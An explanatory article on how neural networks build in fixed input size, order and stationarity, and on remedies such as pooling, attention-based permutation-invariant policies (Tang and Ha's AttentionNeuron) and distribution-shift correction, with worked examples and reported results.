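# Fixed Input Size, Fixed Order and Stationary Data: Why Trained Neural Networks Fail When Conditions Change, and How They Can Adapt

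## What a trained network takes for granted about its input

A neural network is a mathematical function with a large number of adjustable coefficients, called weights. During training, an algorithm runs the network on example inputs, compares each output with the right answer, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. In most applications, the developer then freezes the weights and uses the network on new inputs, a stage called deployment. In *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence*, Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026) call this approach the train-then-infer paradigm and argue that a frozen model inevitably loses accuracy as real data move away from the training data.

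The paradigm rests on the assumptions that every input has the same number of components, that the components always arrive in the same order, and that the process generating the data does not change (stationarity). Nobody has to state these assumptions, because training builds them into the weights. An input of the wrong size often stops the program with an error message, but if the order or the data source changes, the network usually produces wrong output in the usual form, without any error message.

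### Weights and input slots

Take a controller with two sensors, one for an angle and one for a speed, and a single output:

$$\text{output} = 2 \times \text{angle} - 1 \times \text{speed}.$$

With an angle of 0.1 and a speed of 3, the output is 0.2 − 3 = −2.8. If someone swaps the two wires, the controller still multiplies the first reading by 2 and subtracts the second, so it computes 2 × 3 − 0.1 = 5.9. A motor driven by this output would push about twice as hard in the opposite direction. Both sensors still work and the weights haven't changed, but the controller applies the weight of 2 to whatever arrives in the first slot, which during training was always the angle.

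A dense layer (also "fully connected layer") does the same arithmetic on a larger scale. It turns $n$ inputs $x_1,\dots,x_n$ into outputs

$$h_i = u_i + \sum_{j=1}^{n} W_{ij}\,x_j ,$$

where $u_i$ is a constant and $W_{ij}$ is the weight from input slot $j$ to output $i$. Each slot has its own column of weights. An extra input has no column to multiply it, and a missing one leaves a column with nothing to multiply, so the layer fixes $n$ for good. The number of weights also grows quickly. Dive into Deep Learning's *From Fully-Connected Layers to Convolutions*, a chapter of an online textbook, gives the example of a one-megapixel photograph and a layer with a thousand outputs: $10^6 \times 10^3 = 10^9$ weights, each of them specific to one pixel location.

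The order of the input slots is arbitrary before training. A developer could shuffle the pixels of every image in the same way, and a dense network trained on the shuffled images would be about as accurate, as Dive into Deep Learning's *Convolutional Neural Networks* points out. Once the weights are fitted, however, the network depends on the order it was trained with. Tang and Ha (2021), in *The Sensory Neuron as a Transformer*, observe that deep learning systems generally cannot handle a sudden reordering of their inputs unless someone retrains the model or puts the inputs back in order by hand.

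### What convolution relaxes

A convolutional layer, the standard building block of image networks before transformers, drops the dependence on absolute location. Its designers want a shift of the image to cause the same shift in the output and nothing else, which is possible only if the weights depend on the offset between an input pixel and an output pixel. For an image $X$ the layer computes

$$H_{i,j} = u + \sum_{a=-\Delta}^{\Delta}\sum_{b=-\Delta}^{\Delta} V_{a,b}\,X_{i+a,\,j+b}.$$

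The weights no longer depend on the indices $i,j$. One small grid of numbers $V$, called a filter, slides over the whole image, and by the count in Dive into Deep Learning, a few hundred weights replace billions. On a larger image, the same filter is applied at more positions.

Image classifiers of the early 2010s typically required inputs of 224 × 224 pixels. He, Zhang and colleagues (2014), in *Spatial Pyramid Pooling in Deep Convolutional Networks for Visual Recognition*, traced the restriction to the dense layers at the end of the network. Developers had been cropping photographs to fit, which can cut off part of the object, or stretching them, which distorts it. He and colleagues inserted a pooling layer before the dense ones. It divides the map of filter responses into a fixed number of bins, whose size scales with the image, and keeps each filter's largest response in each bin. Grids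 of 3 × 3, 2 × 2 and 1 × 1 give 14 bins, so with 256 filters the dense layer receives 14 × 256 = 3,584 numbers whether the map measures 13 × 13 (from a 224-pixel image) or 10 × 10 (from a 180-pixel one). A simpler version averages each filter's responses over the entire image. *Size Matters* (2021) explains that this global average pooling makes the network effectively independent of input size.

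"Agnostic" here means only that the network can still compute an output when the input size changes. Accuracy may still drop, because a filter of fixed width covers a smaller part of an object when the object takes up more pixels. A convolution also still depends on order, because it treats neighbouring slots as neighbouring parts of the scene. Shuffling an image violates this assumption as thoroughly as swapping wires violates the controller's.

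### What attention relaxes, and what positional encoding puts back

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced the transformer, the architecture behind today's large language models. A transformer cuts its input into tokens, such as pieces of words or patches of an image, and represents each token as a vector. From each vector, three learned matrices produce a query, a key and a value. The match between one token's query and another's key determines how much of the second token's value flows to the first. With all queries, keys and values stacked as the rows of $Q$, $K$ and $V$,

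$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V,\qquad \text{softmax}(z)_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}.$$

Here $d_k$ is the number of entries in each key vector. The softmax turns each row of scores into positive weights that sum to one. Dividing the scores by $\sqrt{d_k}$ keeps them from growing with $d_k$, since large scores would push the softmax into a region where training barely changes the network's parameters.

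A small example shows how attention handles input size and order. Suppose a query has scores of 0 and 1.1 against two tokens. The exponentials are 1 and about 3, so the attention weights are 1/4 and 3/4. If the tokens' values are 8 and 4, the output is 2 + 3 = 5. Swapping the tokens doesn't change the output, because each token keeps its own key and value and a sum doesn't depend on order. Adding a third token with score 0 and value 8 changes the weights to 1/5, 3/5 and 1/5 and the output to 5.6. This requires no new trained coefficients, because the matrices that produce queries, keys and values are the same for every token. Vaswani and colleagues also apply the small dense network that follows each attention step to each position "separately and identically".

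A function $f$ is permutation-invariant if reordering its inputs leaves the output unchanged, so that $f(x[s]) = f(x)$ for every reordering $s$. A function $h$ is permutation-equivariant if its outputs are reordered in the same way as its inputs, so that $h(x[s]) = h(x)[s]$. Self-attention, in which the queries come from the tokens themselves, is equivariant, as *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) proves. Let $X$ hold one token per row and let $P$ be a matrix that reorders rows. Replacing $X$ with $PX$ turns $Q$, $K$ and $V$ into $PQ$, $PK$ and $PV$, and the scores $S$ into $PSP^{\top}$. The softmax works row by row, so the attention weights $A$ become $PAP^{\top}$. The output is then $PAP^{\top}PV = PAV$, which is the old output with its rows reordered. To get full invariance, Tang and Ha use constant queries that do not depend on the input, an idea they adopt from the earlier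 Set Transformer. Reordering the input then reorders only the rows of $K$ and $V$, and the output stays the same because it is a weighted sum over the tokens, which does not depend on their order. The size of the output depends only on the number of queries.

This is ideal for a controller with interchangeable wires but a defect for language, because "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" contain the same tokens. Cirrincione (2026), in *On the Geometry of Positional Encodings in Transformers*, extends the equivariance argument to a full stack of layers and concludes that a transformer without a positional signal cannot solve any task in which word order affects the right answer. The theorem is stated for any transformer, which is too broad, because the proof requires every token to attend to every other. *Deep learning for pedestrians* (2025) notes that equivariance fails under a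 causal mask, which stops each token in a text generator from attending to later ones. The first token can then attend to one token and the tenth to ten, so the network gets some information about position even without a positional signal.

The usual remedy is explicit. A positional encoding is a signal that marks where each token stands. Vaswani and colleagues added to each token's vector a second vector of sines and cosines,

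$$PE_{(pos,\,2i)} = \sin\!\big(pos/10000^{2i/d}\big),\qquad PE_{(pos,\,2i+1)} = \cos\!\big(pos/10000^{2i/d}\big),$$

where $pos$ is the position, $d$ the length of the vector and $i$ counts through its components in pairs. The wavelengths run from $2\pi$ to $10000 \cdot 2\pi$, so some components change from one token to the next and others hardly move over thousands of tokens. For a fixed distance $k$, the encoding of position $pos+k$ is a linear function of the encoding of $pos$, which Vaswani and colleagues hoped would make relative distances easy to learn. (Many later models use RoPE, which rotates the query and key vectors instead.)

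Position encodings reintroduce the assumptions about size and order. Vaswani and colleagues also tried a learned table with one vector for each position and found nearly identical results, but such a table has no vectors for positions beyond its end. They preferred sines and cosines, which can be computed for any position, because these might allow longer sequences than those in training. However, the weights that process the encodings are trained only on the positions that occur in the training data. Cirrincione argues that if swapping any two positions raises the training loss, then under conditions that ordinary text satisfies, the best learned encoding gives each position a different vector. Training on data where order matters thus makes the network depend on order, even though attention alone would not.

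### The average loss, and where stationarity comes in

Training minimises an average. With examples $(x_1,y_1),\dots,(x_n,y_n)$, a network $f_\theta$ with weights $\theta$, and a loss $\ell$ that measures how bad a prediction is, the objective is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),y_i\big)\;\approx\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim p}\big[\ell\big(f_\theta(x),y\big)\big].$$

The algorithm can compute the left side, but the developer cares about the right side, the expected loss over everything the source $p$ could produce. Statistical theory justifies the approximation if the examples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each is a separate draw from the same distribution. A thousand near-copies of one photograph add a thousand terms to the sum but only about as much information as one photograph. If the examples come from another distribution, the sum approximates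 a different expectation.

An average also counts each kind of input in proportion to how often it occurred in training. Suppose 95% of a classifier's training photographs show daylight and 5% show night, and its error rate is 2% on the daylight photographs and 40% on the night ones. The overall error is 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 40% = 3.9%. If the classifier is then used where half the photographs are taken at night, its overall error rises to 21%, even though its weights are the same.

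Ordinary training practice builds in stationarity at three points. The first is shuffling, which draws small batches at random, so a single batch can mix examples from January and December. Each batch then resembles the whole dataset, which makes training steadier but averages out any trend over time.

Developers then test the network on a part of the data they set aside and report its accuracy on that part. These examples come from the same source as the training examples, so they measure how well the network does if nothing changes. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) point out in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that this estimate depends on the i.i.d. assumption and is no longer valid once the distribution shifts. Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift* describes a startup that was developing a blood test for a disease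 that mainly affects older men. Blood from healthy older men was hard to get, so the company used student donors as the healthy group. A classifier could have separated the two groups almost perfectly by age, hormone levels or alcohol consumption, and a held-out sample of the same patients and students would have shown the same high accuracy.

Finally, the weights are frozen after training. The same chapter describes a cat detector built into a cat door, which the maker installs in a customer's home and, barring extreme circumstances, never updates. This is sensible if next year's cats come from the same distribution as last year's. The introductory machine learning notes from Princeton give the general rule that a fitted model's predictions are valid only for data from the distribution it was fitted on.

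### Three ways for the data to change

A distribution shift is any difference between the training data and the data a network receives in use. The training data come from the source distribution, $p_S(x,y)$, and the data in use come from the target distribution, $p_T(x,y)$. Researchers classify shifts by which part of the distribution stays the same.

- Covariate shift: $p_S(x) \neq p_T(x)$, but $p_S(y\mid x) = p_T(y\mid x)$. The inputs change and the correct answer for a given input does not. An example is a cat-and-dog classifier trained on photographs and tested on cartoons.
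- Label shift: $p_S(y) \neq p_T(y)$, but $p_S(x\mid y) = p_T(x\mid y)$. The classes change in frequency and each class looks as it did before. A disease becomes more common while its symptoms stay the same.
- Concept drift: $p_S(y\mid x) \neq p_T(y\mid x)$. The correct answer for a given input changes. In an example from *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (2018), a model predicts whether flu patients will recover or develop complications, and doctors later begin to count further outcomes as complications.

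Usage varies. *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2022) calls label shift "prior probability shift" and, in the main form of its definition of concept shift, requires $p(x)$ to stay the same. One reason for the stricter definition is that label shift also changes $p(y\mid x)$, through Bayes' rule. Suppose 80% of people with flu have a fever, and 10% of people without it do. If 10% of a clinic's patients have flu, the chance that a feverish patient has it is 0.08/(0.08 + 0.09), or 47%. If flu spreads to 40% of patients and the fever rates stay the same, the chance rises to 0.32/(0.32 + 0.06), or 84%. The term "concept drift" is most useful for changes that class frequencies do not explain.

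### Why no method can handle every shift

The clinic also shows that unlabelled data may not reveal which kind of shift has occurred. At first 17% of its patients have a fever. Later 38% do, and nobody has yet run any flu tests. This could be label shift, where flu now affects 40% of patients and a feverish patient has it with a probability of 84%. It could also be covariate shift, where more patients are feverish for whatever reason and the probability that each of them has flu is still 47%. Both explanations fit the 38% fever rate exactly, but a rule that diagnoses flu in everyone with a fever would be right for 86% of patients under label shift and about 78% under covariate shift. Garg and colleagues construct the same ambiguity with two bell curves. They prove that the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier on the target data can be determined only if the assumptions about the shift single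 out one $p_T(y\mid x)$, so no method of estimating accuracy works for every kind of shift.

Assuming a particular kind of shift makes it possible to correct for it. If the clinic is sure that it faces label shift, it can calculate the new frequency $q$ of flu from unlabelled patients. The fever rule flags 80% of patients with flu and 10% of the others, and it now flags 38% of all patients, so $0.8q + 0.1(1-q) = 0.38$ and $q = 0.4$. With more classes, the same reasoning gives a system of linear equations. Covariate shift can be corrected by weighting each training example by $p_T(x)/p_S(x)$, the ratio of its probability in use to its probability in training, and refitting the model with those weights. This fails for inputs that could never have occurred in training, because the ratio is infinite. Cartoons come close to this case for a model trained only on photographs.

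The limiting case is a complete flip of the labels. Let the photographs of cats and dogs keep exactly the same distribution, $p_S(x) = p_T(x)$, while every cat becomes a "dog" and every dog a "cat":

$$p_T(y\mid x) = 1 - p_S(y\mid x).$$

If the labels "cat" and "dog" were swapped, a classifier with 95% accuracy would fall to 5%. The photographs, the classifier's outputs and its confidence in them would be statistically the same as before, because all of them depend on $x$ alone. No procedure that uses only unlabelled inputs could detect the change, however much data it collected. A complete swap is unrealistic, but partial versions are realistic. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) tested a set of warning signals on pure concept drift, where the link between features and outcomes changes but the features do not. None of the signals changed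 at all in any time window, in either of the two domains tested.

Shifts in practice are often milder than the theorem's worst case. Garg and colleagues went on to propose an estimator that predicts accuracy from the share of inputs on which a model's confidence exceeds a threshold. On image and text benchmarks, its errors were two to four times smaller than those of earlier methods, though they note that it must also fail on some shifts. Unlabelled data alone cannot show whether a particular shift is mild, but labels can, even if they arrive late. If the correct answer arrives after each prediction, a model of the drift can be used to predict the next step.

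### Five kinds of remedy

Full retraining means collecting a new dataset and fitting all the weights from scratch. For some changes there is little alternative. If the task switches overnight from distinguishing cats and dogs to distinguishing white and black animals, Dive into Deep Learning offers no better option than collecting new labels and training from scratch. Most changes are smaller, and there are five kinds of remedy that take less work than full retraining.

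1. An architecture without the assumption. Pooling removes the fixed image size, and attention with constant queries removes the fixed order. The developer still trains the network, but only once and before the change, so nothing needs refitting when the change comes. The catch is that someone must have foreseen it.

2. A rescaled computation with unchanged weights. Here the developer alters a quantity that enters the formulas, such as the resolution of an image or the numbering of positions in a text, so that the weights again receive values like those in training. In its pure form this needs no new dataset and no training steps.

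3. Re-estimated statistics or a few updated weights. Some layers store averages of the training data (batch normalization is the standard example), and one can compute these afresh from the new inputs. One can also train a small subset of the weights and leave the rest alone. Either way, most of what the original training produced survives, and unlabelled inputs may be enough. Niu and colleagues warn that statistics from an unrepresentative batch mislead, and that updates which reward confidence can reinforce confident mistakes.

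4. New information supplied as input. A language model that lacks a recent fact can receive it in a document alongside the question. This changes no weights, and the effect ends when the document leaves the input.

5. Continued training. The developer starts from the existing weights and runs further update steps on new data. All the weights may move, as in full retraining, but they begin from a useful state and usually need far less data. The old values are also what the method puts at risk: a network can lose earlier abilities as it trains on new data, and after long training of this sort it may lose some of its capacity to learn. Niu and colleagues recommend the smallest update that captures the expected shift, and a way to undo large ones.

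## A control policy whose sensors are reordered

Tang and Ha used standard simulated control tasks to measure how a trained controller performs when its sensor inputs are reordered. The controller is a policy, a network that receives the current sensor readings at each time step and outputs an action, such as a force on a motor. Training aims for a high total reward over an episode, which is one attempt at the task.

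In the first task, a cart on a track must swing a hinged pole upright and keep it there. The policy receives five numbers: the cart's position and velocity, the cosine and sine of the pole's angle, and the pole's angular velocity. At each step, the policy earns more reward the closer the cart is to the centre and the pole is to vertical. An episode lasts at most 1,000 steps. An ordinary dense network with 16 hidden units scored 593 on average, but 38 when it received the same five numbers in random order. On a simulated four-legged walker with 28 inputs and eight joints, shuffling the inputs cut a dense network's score from 2,700 to 232.

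Tang and Ha note that shuffling the inputs during training as well gives approximate invariance at best, and only if the network has the capacity to memorise all the orders. The number of orders grows from 120 for five inputs to about 3 × 10²⁹ for 28. Pedersen and Risi (2022), in *Minimal Neural Network Models for Permutation Invariant Agents*, add that a network can't interpolate between orders. No order lies halfway between two others, whereas a classifier trained on photographs rotated by 10 and 20 degrees can probably handle a rotation of 15.

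### What an order-free network can compute

The alternative is a network whose output cannot depend on the order of its inputs, which severely restricts a simple controller. If the output is $w_1 \times \text{angle} + w_2 \times \text{speed}$, swapping the wires always leaves it unchanged only if $w_1 = w_2$, so the controller can add its readings but can't compute 2 × angle − speed. *Deep Sets* (Zaheer, Kottur and colleagues, 2017) proves a similar result for a dense layer with $M$ inputs and $M$ outputs, which is permutation-equivariant only if all the diagonal entries of its weight matrix are equal and all the off-diagonal entries are equal. With 28 inputs, such a layer has two free weights instead of 784.

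An order-free network can do much more if each input passes through a nonlinear function before the sum. Zaheer and colleagues study functions of the form

$$f(X) = \rho\Big(\sum_{x \in X} \phi(x)\Big),$$

where $\phi$ is the same for every element and $\rho$ processes the total. Every such function is permutation-invariant, because a sum is. They also prove the converse for elements from a countable collection: every invariant function has this form. To see why, let $\phi$ assign each possible element its own power of ten. A total of $10^2 + 10^5 = 100{,}100$ then shows exactly which two elements are in the set, and $\rho$ can compute anything from that. For real numbers, such as sensor readings, they could prove the result only for sets of a fixed size. *Advances in Set Function Learning* (2025) states that case as an approximation: functions of this form come arbitrarily close to any continuous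 invariant function.

The form also accepts sets of any size. Zaheer and colleagues trained a network to add up at most ten digits and tested it on as many as 100. It did much better than recurrent networks, which read their inputs one at a time and keep a memory. When the inputs were images of handwritten digits, its accuracy fell as the sets grew, by about as much as would be expected from its errors on single digits. If the network misreads 1% of digits, for example, about 40% of sums over 50 digits contain at least one mistake.

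A plain sum processes each element separately, which makes it hard to learn how elements relate to one another. *Set Transformer* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018) lets the elements attend to one another and replaces the sum with attention whose queries, called "seed vectors", are learned and do not depend on the input. On a toy task, finding the largest number in a set, the attention version had a mean absolute error of 0.21, compared with 2.13 for a network that averaged the elements. A network that took the maximum had an error of 0.14, but its designer had to know in advance that the maximum was the right operation.

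The theorem does not solve the control problem by itself, because it covers only invariant functions. The right force on the cart is not an invariant function of the five current readings, since it depends on which one is the angle. An order-free policy therefore needs another way to identify what each reading means. Tang and Ha get this information from how each signal changes over time.

### One small network per sensor

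Their remedy is a layer called AttentionNeuron, which sits in front of an ordinary policy network. It works as follows.

1. Each sensor reading $o_t[i]$ goes into its own copy of a small network. All copies have the same weights, so no weight belongs to a particular slot.
2. Each copy computes a key, $f_k(o_t[i], a_{t-1})$, from its own reading and the policy's previous action $a_{t-1}$. For the pole and the walker, $f_k$ is an LSTM, a recurrent network with a memory, so the key depends on the signal's history since the episode began.
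3. Each copy also passes on a value, $f_v(o_t[i])$. In these two tasks it is simply the reading.
4. A fixed set of queries $Q$, 16 for the pole and 32 for the walker, is compared with the keys. Tang and Ha use the transformer's sine and cosine encodings as the queries, but only as a convenient set of distinct constants.
5. Attention then produces one weighted sum of the sensors' values for each query.

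With the keys and values stacked as the rows of $K$ and $V$, the output is

$$m_t = \sigma\!\left(\frac{(QW_q)(KW_k)^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_q}}\right)VW_v ,$$

where $W_q$, $W_k$ and $W_v$ are matrices and $d_q$ is the length of each projected query. In the image tasks $\sigma$ is the softmax. For the pole and the walker it is the hyperbolic tangent, which squeezes each score to between −1 and 1, so the weights can be negative and need not sum to one. On the pole task, a final linear layer turns the 16 numbers in $m_t$ into a force on the cart.

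The history matters because a single reading of 0.3 could be a position, a sine or a velocity. These signals behave differently over several steps, so the LSTM can learn to produce a different key for each kind. This may not be enough on a legged robot, where most readings are joint angles and velocities that have the same range and change in similar ways. The keys therefore also include the previous action. If the policy has just driven one joint and a reading changes in response, that reading probably comes from that joint.

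### Why the sum ignores order

Take three sensors with keys $k_1, k_2, k_3$ and values $v_1, v_2, v_3$, all single numbers, and leave out the constant matrices. For a query $q$ the layer computes

$$m = \sigma(qk_1)v_1 + \sigma(qk_2)v_2 + \sigma(qk_3)v_3 .$$

If the signals arrive in the order 3, 1, 2, each one brings its own key and value along, and the layer computes

$$m' = \sigma(qk_3)v_3 + \sigma(qk_1)v_1 + \sigma(qk_2)v_2 = m .$$

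For example, with weights of 0.5, −0.2 and 0.9 and readings of 2, 5 and 1, the first order gives 1 − 1 + 0.9 = 0.9 and the second gives 0.9 + 1 − 1 = 0.9. As long as the queries are constant, the same argument works for $N$ sensors and for the softmax, whose denominator is also a sum over all the sensors.

A fourth sensor adds a fourth term, so the number of outputs stays the same, but their size may change. Duplicating all three sensors makes the hyperbolic-tangent version give 1.8 instead of 0.9, and the next layer was trained on totals like 0.9. For this reason, Tang and Ha multiplied the layer's output by 0.5 in their tests with ten inputs. The softmax version would give the same output after the duplication, because each weight would halve.

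The proof also assumes that each LSTM receives the same signal throughout the episode. If someone swaps the angle and speed wires halfway through, the LSTM that was receiving the angle now receives the speed, but its memory still reflects the angle. The swap therefore changes the keys as well as their order, so the proof does not apply again until the memories reflect the new signals.

### Results with shuffled, extra and missing inputs

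Tang and Ha trained the new policy with its five inputs in a fixed order, then tested it on the pole task over 1,000 episodes per condition.

| Policy | 5 inputs, in order | 5 inputs, shuffled | 10 inputs, each signal twice | 5 inputs plus 5 of noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense network trained on 5 inputs | 593 | 38 | cannot run | cannot run |
| Dense network trained on 10 inputs | cannot run | cannot run | 593 | 137 |
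| AttentionNeuron policy trained on 5 inputs | 472 | 471 | 471 | 461 |

Shuffling lowered the new policy's score by one point, which is well within chance. Adding noise channels lowered it by only 11 points, which is more surprising because the proof doesn't guarantee that useless channels are harmless. The policy had never received a noise channel in training, and the factor of 0.5 also halved the contribution of the five real signals.

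On the walker, the new policy scored 2,576 with shuffled inputs, close to the 2,700 that the dense network scored with inputs in their original order. Tang and Ha also tried to convert an existing policy through behaviour cloning, which trains a new network to copy the recorded actions of an old one. A copy with the same architecture as the new policy scored 2,034 on shuffled inputs and varied widely between episodes, while a larger copy scored 2,579. A developer who has a good fixed-order policy can therefore use it as a teacher, though the copy may need to be larger.

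For the video game Pong, Tang and Ha cut the screen into 196 patches of 6 × 6 pixels and treated each patch as a sensor. Here the keys come from the previous action and the differences between consecutive frames, and a convolutional network processes the layer's output as a 20 × 20 grid. The policy, trained to imitate a conventional one, consistently reached the maximum score of 21 on shuffled screens. They also trained versions on incomplete screens. A policy trained with 80% of the patches missing rarely won under those conditions, but it did fairly well when given the whole screen.

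Tang and Ha used CarRacing, a driving game, to test a different kind of change. The new policy scored 801 on the original track, against 901 for an earlier attention-based policy. They then replaced the green grass beside the road with four unfamiliar pictures. The earlier policy's scores fell below zero on all four, while the new policy scored 646, 503, 661 and 171. When they added random distortions to the earlier policy's training, it did better than the new policy on one background (709 against 503), about equally well on another, slightly worse on a third, and still failed on the last. Order invariance doesn't by itself make a policy robust to new scenery. Tang and Ha suspect that the new policy was more robust because the layer had learned to discard information irrelevant to driving.

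### The cost of identifying each sensor

On the original pole task, the new policy scores about 20% less than the dense network (472 against 593). Tang and Ha attribute this to the first steps of each episode, when the layer has not yet received enough history to tell the signals apart. The new policy's scores vary widely, with a standard deviation of 426, but the dense network's vary about as much (433), so most of the spread probably comes from the random starting positions. Training also takes about 57 million attempts to balance the pole (14,000 rounds of 4,096 episodes each).

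The costs are much higher if the order keeps changing during an episode.

| Steps between reshuffles | Pole | Walker | Pong | CarRacing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 107 | 2,053 | −20 | 732 |
| 100 | 242 | 2,406 | −10 | 768 |
| 200 | 318 | 2,493 | −2 | 774 |
| 500 | 407 | 2,548 | 18 | 805 |
| Never | 472 | 2,576 | 21 | 801 |

After each reshuffle the layer has to identify the signals again. With a reshuffle every 25 steps, the pole policy keeps 23% of its score, and the Pong policy loses almost every point, scoring close to the minimum of −21. The walker keeps 80% and the car 91%. This is plausibly because a brief lapse does more harm in the first two tasks. A fallen pole has to be swung up again and a missed ball loses a point, but a walker that stumbles or a car that drifts can usually continue. The "never" row of the table applies to a technician who crosses two wires during a repair.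 A loose connection that keeps switching channels would be closer to the rows at the top.

*S2M-Trek* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem with objects instead of sensors. A robot with wheeled legs carries up to five identical steel balls on an open plate, and its policy receives the four most recent snapshots of the balls' positions and velocities. Because the balls are identical, ball 1 in one snapshot may be ball 3 in the next. A common design joins the four entries in each slot and then sums over the slots. The result stays the same if all four snapshots are reordered in the same way, but it can change if they are reordered differently. For one such policy, trained without shuffling, relabelling the balls cut the two-ball success rate from 91% to 53%.

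Chen and colleagues address this by summing over the balls within each snapshot and then combining the four totals, so labels never carry over between snapshots. In simulation, this policy carried five balls without dropping any in all 100 test episodes. They also ran a version on a physical robot with one to five balls, using a pressure-sensitive plate, but did not measure its success rate. The method suits interchangeable balls that each come with a position. It is less suitable for unlabelled sensors of different kinds, because it discards the link between a signal's successive values, which Tang and Ha use to identify the signal.

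### Simpler networks without attention

A policy does not need attention to handle inputs that change in order or number. Pedersen and Risi reduce the problem to two requirements. For order invariance, training must not tie any weight to a particular input slot. For size invariance, the network must combine its inputs into a representation that does not grow with their number. The simplest way to meet both is to pass every input through a copy of the same recurrent unit and average the outputs. Another recurrent unit then processes the average and sends feedback to the input units.

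They tested this design on three simple tasks, including one in which a cart only has to keep a pole balanced. On that task, where the maximum score is about 500, the averaging network scored 485 with a random order that stayed the same throughout each episode and 482 with a new order every five steps. An ordinary recurrent network scored 173 and 23. The averaging network's scores are much higher than the 107 in the table above, but the tasks are also much easier, with two to six inputs and two or three actions to choose from.

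Pedersen and Risi also built a version with no memory, which scored 496 when its inputs were reshuffled every five steps. Such a network cannot use a signal's history, so some symmetric function of the four current readings must be good enough to balance the pole. It also has no memory that a reshuffle could make outdated. But most training runs in which the input units had no memory failed to find a solution within the limit of 5,000 generations, while the recurrent versions succeeded within hundreds.

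Muzaffar, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Sensory Neurons*, kept the attention and tried to shorten the training. They replace the keys with

$$K' = K^2 + 2K + Q\,|1 + K| ,$$

which lets the attention scores depend on the keys in a more complicated way. Training on the pole task converged after 5,000 iterations instead of 14,000, and on the walker it took nine days instead of 36. After 5,000 iterations the new version scored 512 on the pole, against 265 for the original design at the same point. They aimed for the same final performance at a lower cost, not for a higher score.

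It is less clear whether the new formula preserves invariance. The formula requires $K$ and $Q$ to match entry by entry, but $K$ has one row per sensor and $Q$ has one row per query (5 and 16 on the pole task). Sensor order still doesn't matter if the program combines every key with the same constants, but it does if the program pairs the first sensor with the first query. Muzaffar and colleagues say that the formula preserves invariance, but they do not compare scores for ordered and shuffled inputs.

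Adeel and Bilal (2026) make that comparison for a closely related formula in *Scalable Machines with Intrinsic Higher Mental-State Dynamics*. They also reran the original code on the pole task. After their longest training run, the original design scored 340 with the sensors either in order or shuffled, which confirms the invariance but not the score of 472. Their modified design scored 538 in order and 536 shuffled, but earlier in training it had scored 428 in order and 267 shuffled. An exactly invariant network would show a gap like that only through chance differences between test episodes.

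### Why the actions cannot be shuffled

All of these methods deal only with inputs. If someone swaps the wires to two motors, the policy sends the right commands to the wrong joints, and nothing in the layer corrects this. A sensor's signal contains evidence of what the sensor measures, but the policy gets evidence of what an output wire controls only after sending a command along it and observing the effect. Tang and Ha conclude that the policy would need feedback from the environment for each action, including the reward, before it could learn what the action does.

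When the motors are rewired, the policy's outputs should also change order to match, so that each command still reaches its own joint. Output units with the same weights and inputs would all produce the same command, which is useless for a walker. Pedersen and Risi therefore gave each output unit its own memory, so that the units can behave differently even though they share weights. On the pole-balancing task, this worked when the order of inputs and outputs was random but fixed within an episode, but it failed more often as reshuffles became more frequent.

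The reason is that the first action after each reshuffle is effectively random. When the only actions are left and right, one trial reveals both. A walker with eight joints has 40,320 possible assignments of commands to joints, and it might fall over while the policy is still testing them.

### Inputs that carry their own labels

Many control problems are easier than the shuffled pole because each input comes with a description of what it is. Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies for Atari games on lists giving each object's type, position and velocity. When they shuffled the lists, dense networks lost 85–93% of their scores. A transformer that averages over the objects lost almost nothing. The transformer has no positional encoding, unlike language models, which can be sensitive to the order of answers or documents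 in a prompt.

In the same experiments, order invariance did not protect against a different change to the inputs. When Derstroff and colleagues shifted all the coordinates by the same amount, the transformer, which shuffling had not affected, lost half its score. Expressing positions relative to the player's own figure removed almost all of that loss. For the dense network, relative positions solved the shift problem but not the shuffling problem, so a designer has to build in each invariance separately.

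Electroencephalography (EEG) records brain activity as voltages from electrodes on the scalp. It provides a test on real data because laboratories use different numbers and layouts of electrodes. *NOMAD-EEG* (2026) describes a model that applies the same weights to every electrode and identifies each one by its position on the head. Reordering the electrodes only reorders the model's internal representation, and none of its weights depend on the number of electrodes. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Fluid Controls* (2026) similarly treats a fluid-control policy's sensors as an unordered set of points with known positions. Unlike the pole policy, both designs need to be given these positions.

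A model that accepts any electrode layout may still perform poorly on some layouts, as *NOMAD-EEG* notes. In *Representational and Functional Robustness to Electrode Montages in EEG Foundation Models*, Steglich, Meyer zu Bexten and colleagues (2026) tested this on four large pretrained EEG models. They trained simple classifiers on the models' outputs, for example to tell whether a person's eyes were open, then removed electrodes. For one model, they compared two ways of combining the channels. With averages over each of ten scalp regions, accuracy fell only a little. It fell more with a learned query that attends to all the channels, much like the queries of Tang and Ha, than with any other method they tested.

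Steglich and colleagues suggest that the learned query is sensitive because it recomputes its summary from whichever channels remain. Attention weights sum to one, so when some channels disappear, their weight shifts to the others, which can change the output even if the remaining signals are the same. The regional averages avoid part of this problem by restoring ten fixed slots, filled according to anatomy instead of wiring. *EEG Foundation Models Need Channel Adaptation, but Fixed Channel Mappings Often Suffice* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a comparison of five models. The one model designed to accept any layout through electrode coordinates still needed adaptation, and its developers had found that it performed worse on an unfamiliar dense layout than a model without coordinates.

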